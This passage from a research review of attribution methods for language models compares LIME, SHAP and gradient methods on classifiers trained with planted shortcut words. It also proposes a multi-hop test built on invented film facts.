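The accuracies are inflated because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same 50 questions. The model's confidence could not separate the two groups, as its AUROC of 0.498 shows, but a favourable threshold still gave it 64% accuracy. AUROC requires no threshold, and the three word-level methods score clearly above chance on it.

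The best method, which Ye and colleagues designed, scores pairs of words instead of single words. It varies the attention weights in one layer at a time and measures how the prediction changes. They attribute its advantage to scoring pairs, because comparing two nationalities depends on how words relate. This explanation is plausible, but the details of the method must also matter, because the other two pairwise methods they tested had accuracies of 56% and 66%, below LIME's.

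The gap between methods almost disappeared on questions that link two facts. For these, Ye and colleagues added sentences that answered only the main part of the question, to test whether they would mislead the model. The best method predicted the outcome on 78% of 50 questions, SHAP on 76% and LIME on 74%. These differences of one or two questions are too small to rank the methods.

These results come from an older reading-comprehension model that selects its answers from a passage, so the 72% may not apply to current generative models. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a partly comparable experiment on a newer model, Llama-3.1-70B, using 200 questions with several documents each. The researchers asked the model which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of questions.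 This experiment tests the model's description of itself and treats the leave-one-out result as the correct answer, so it cannot show how well masking scores predict the effect of a changed fact.

### Models trained to use planted words

Researchers can control the cause more tightly through training. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial words to film reviews and online comments, and set each label according to those words. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, as classifiers on a mixture of these examples and the original data.

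Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one word determined the label. In the second, that word counted only if another special word was present. In the third, two words appeared together and their order determined the label. To keep the model from treating any example with a special word as artificial, they put single words from the two-word rules into ordinary examples without changing the labels.

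Two checks confirmed that the models used the rules. Models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate on new examples containing the planted words, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A correct explanation of the first group's predictions should therefore identify the planted words. The results were very similar when the planted rule always contradicted the original label, so the rest of the review is unlikely to have produced the same prediction.

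The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range over three datasets. A method had to find one word for the first rule and two for the others. LIME used 3,000 masks and replaced hidden words with a token for unknown words.

| Planted rule | LIME, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient size, BERT | Gradient size, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
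| Word that needs another | 0.59–0.88 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Order of two words | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME found single words almost perfectly, but when two words worked together, it often missed one of them. Remembered facts might explain such misses on HotpotQA, but not here, because the classifiers had learned rules that required both words.

The ranking of methods also depended on the model. Gradient size was the best choice for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only about half of a two-word rule. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method that works for one model or a simple rule may not work for others. Their figures come from a single trained copy of each model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

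Knowing the cause also helps to choose between replacement rules, which removal tests could not do. For BERT on short film reviews, LIME found 88% of the words in the second rule when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but only 62% when it used BERT's mask token. Deleting words was worse on average than replacing them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token worked better because the classifier had seen it during training on the task. These results are for single words, and deleting whole sentences from a language model's context may have different effects.

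### From one strong cause to several weak ones

The tests with inserted instructions show that masking can find a single sentence that controls the answer. Multi-hop evidence is harder to find because each fact matters only when the others are present. With equal weights on all masks, a surrogate gives a score of 1 to a sentence that determines the answer alone, 0.5 to each of two necessary sentences, and 0.125 to each of four. MuSiQue questions need up to four facts, so the signal from each can be much weaker against the same background noise.

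Distractors make the difference larger. An instruction to give a particular answer usually looks nothing like the surrounding article, but s6 closely resembles s4. If the model confuses the two people, hiding s6 can change the answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the chain of facts.

Attribution can also miss a step when influence passes through text the model itself wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary attribution selected one sentence that could not have produced the answer by itself. A method that also followed influence through the generated text selected all three relevant sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through conversations step by step, and reports that this recovers chains of dependence with both ContextCite scores and attention.

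### A multi-hop test with invented facts

A closer test would use several ordinary facts, all necessary and none available from the model's training. Some material for such a test already exists. *CRiT-QA* (2026) takes MuSiQue questions, which come with their reasoning steps, and uses a language model to rewrite the chain of facts and the supporting passages around fictional entities. It tests whether models can reason through the new chain, but not whether explanations identify it. ConFiQA-MR pairs original contexts with altered ones and labels the reasoning path in each. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses it to test question answering.

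The following design is a proposal that combines these ideas with an attribution test. Suppose the question asks where the director of the invented film *Harbour Nine* was born, and the context includes these four sentences among its distractors:

- f1: Ansel Vorrin directed *Harbour Nine*.
- f2: Ansel Vorrin was born in Keldria.
- f3: Mira Teld wrote the music for *Harbour Nine*.
- f4: Mira Teld was born in Ostany.

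The researcher would first check that the model's answers follow the facts in each version:

| Version | Change to the context | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | Keldria |
| Different director | f1 names Mira Teld | Ostany |
| Different birthplace | f2 names Belmora | Belmora |
| Missing fact | f1 or f2 removed | no longer reliably Keldria |
| Duplicate fact | another sentence repeats f1 in different words | Keldria, even if one copy is removed |

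Like s6 in the film example, f4 adds a second birthplace to the context, so the model can't answer by picking the only one there. The missing-fact version should use several generated answers or the probability of "Keldria", because without f1 the model may still pick the correct one of the two places by chance.

If the model passes these checks, an accurate explanation of the original answer should rank f1 and f2 above everything else. If the director is changed, it should rank the changed f1 and f4 highest, and f2 lower than before. Researchers could report AUROC and precision for the top two sentences, then repeat the test with more distractors and with three or four necessary facts. They should also report how often each fact is found, since an average could hide the fact that a method always finds the birthplace but misses the director.

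The duplicate version needs different expectations for each method. If the answer requires f2 and at least one copy of f1, the ideal scores are:

| Method | f2 | Each copy of f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All three sets of scores are correct by their own definitions, so the researcher should decide beforehand which one the test will reward.

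When the model answers correctly, the sentences that caused the answer are also the ones that support it, so a method could still pass in this design by solving the question from the context, without querying the model. Training a second model, as Bastings and colleagues did with their classifiers, would separate the sentences that cause the answer from those that support it. This model would learn to answer questions about a film's director with the composer's birthplace. Given the original context, it should answer "Ostany", and changing f3 or f4 should change that answer while changing f1 or f2 should not. An accurate explanation would rank f3 and f4 first for the second model and f1 and f2 first for the original one, even though the question, context and annotated evidence are the same for both.
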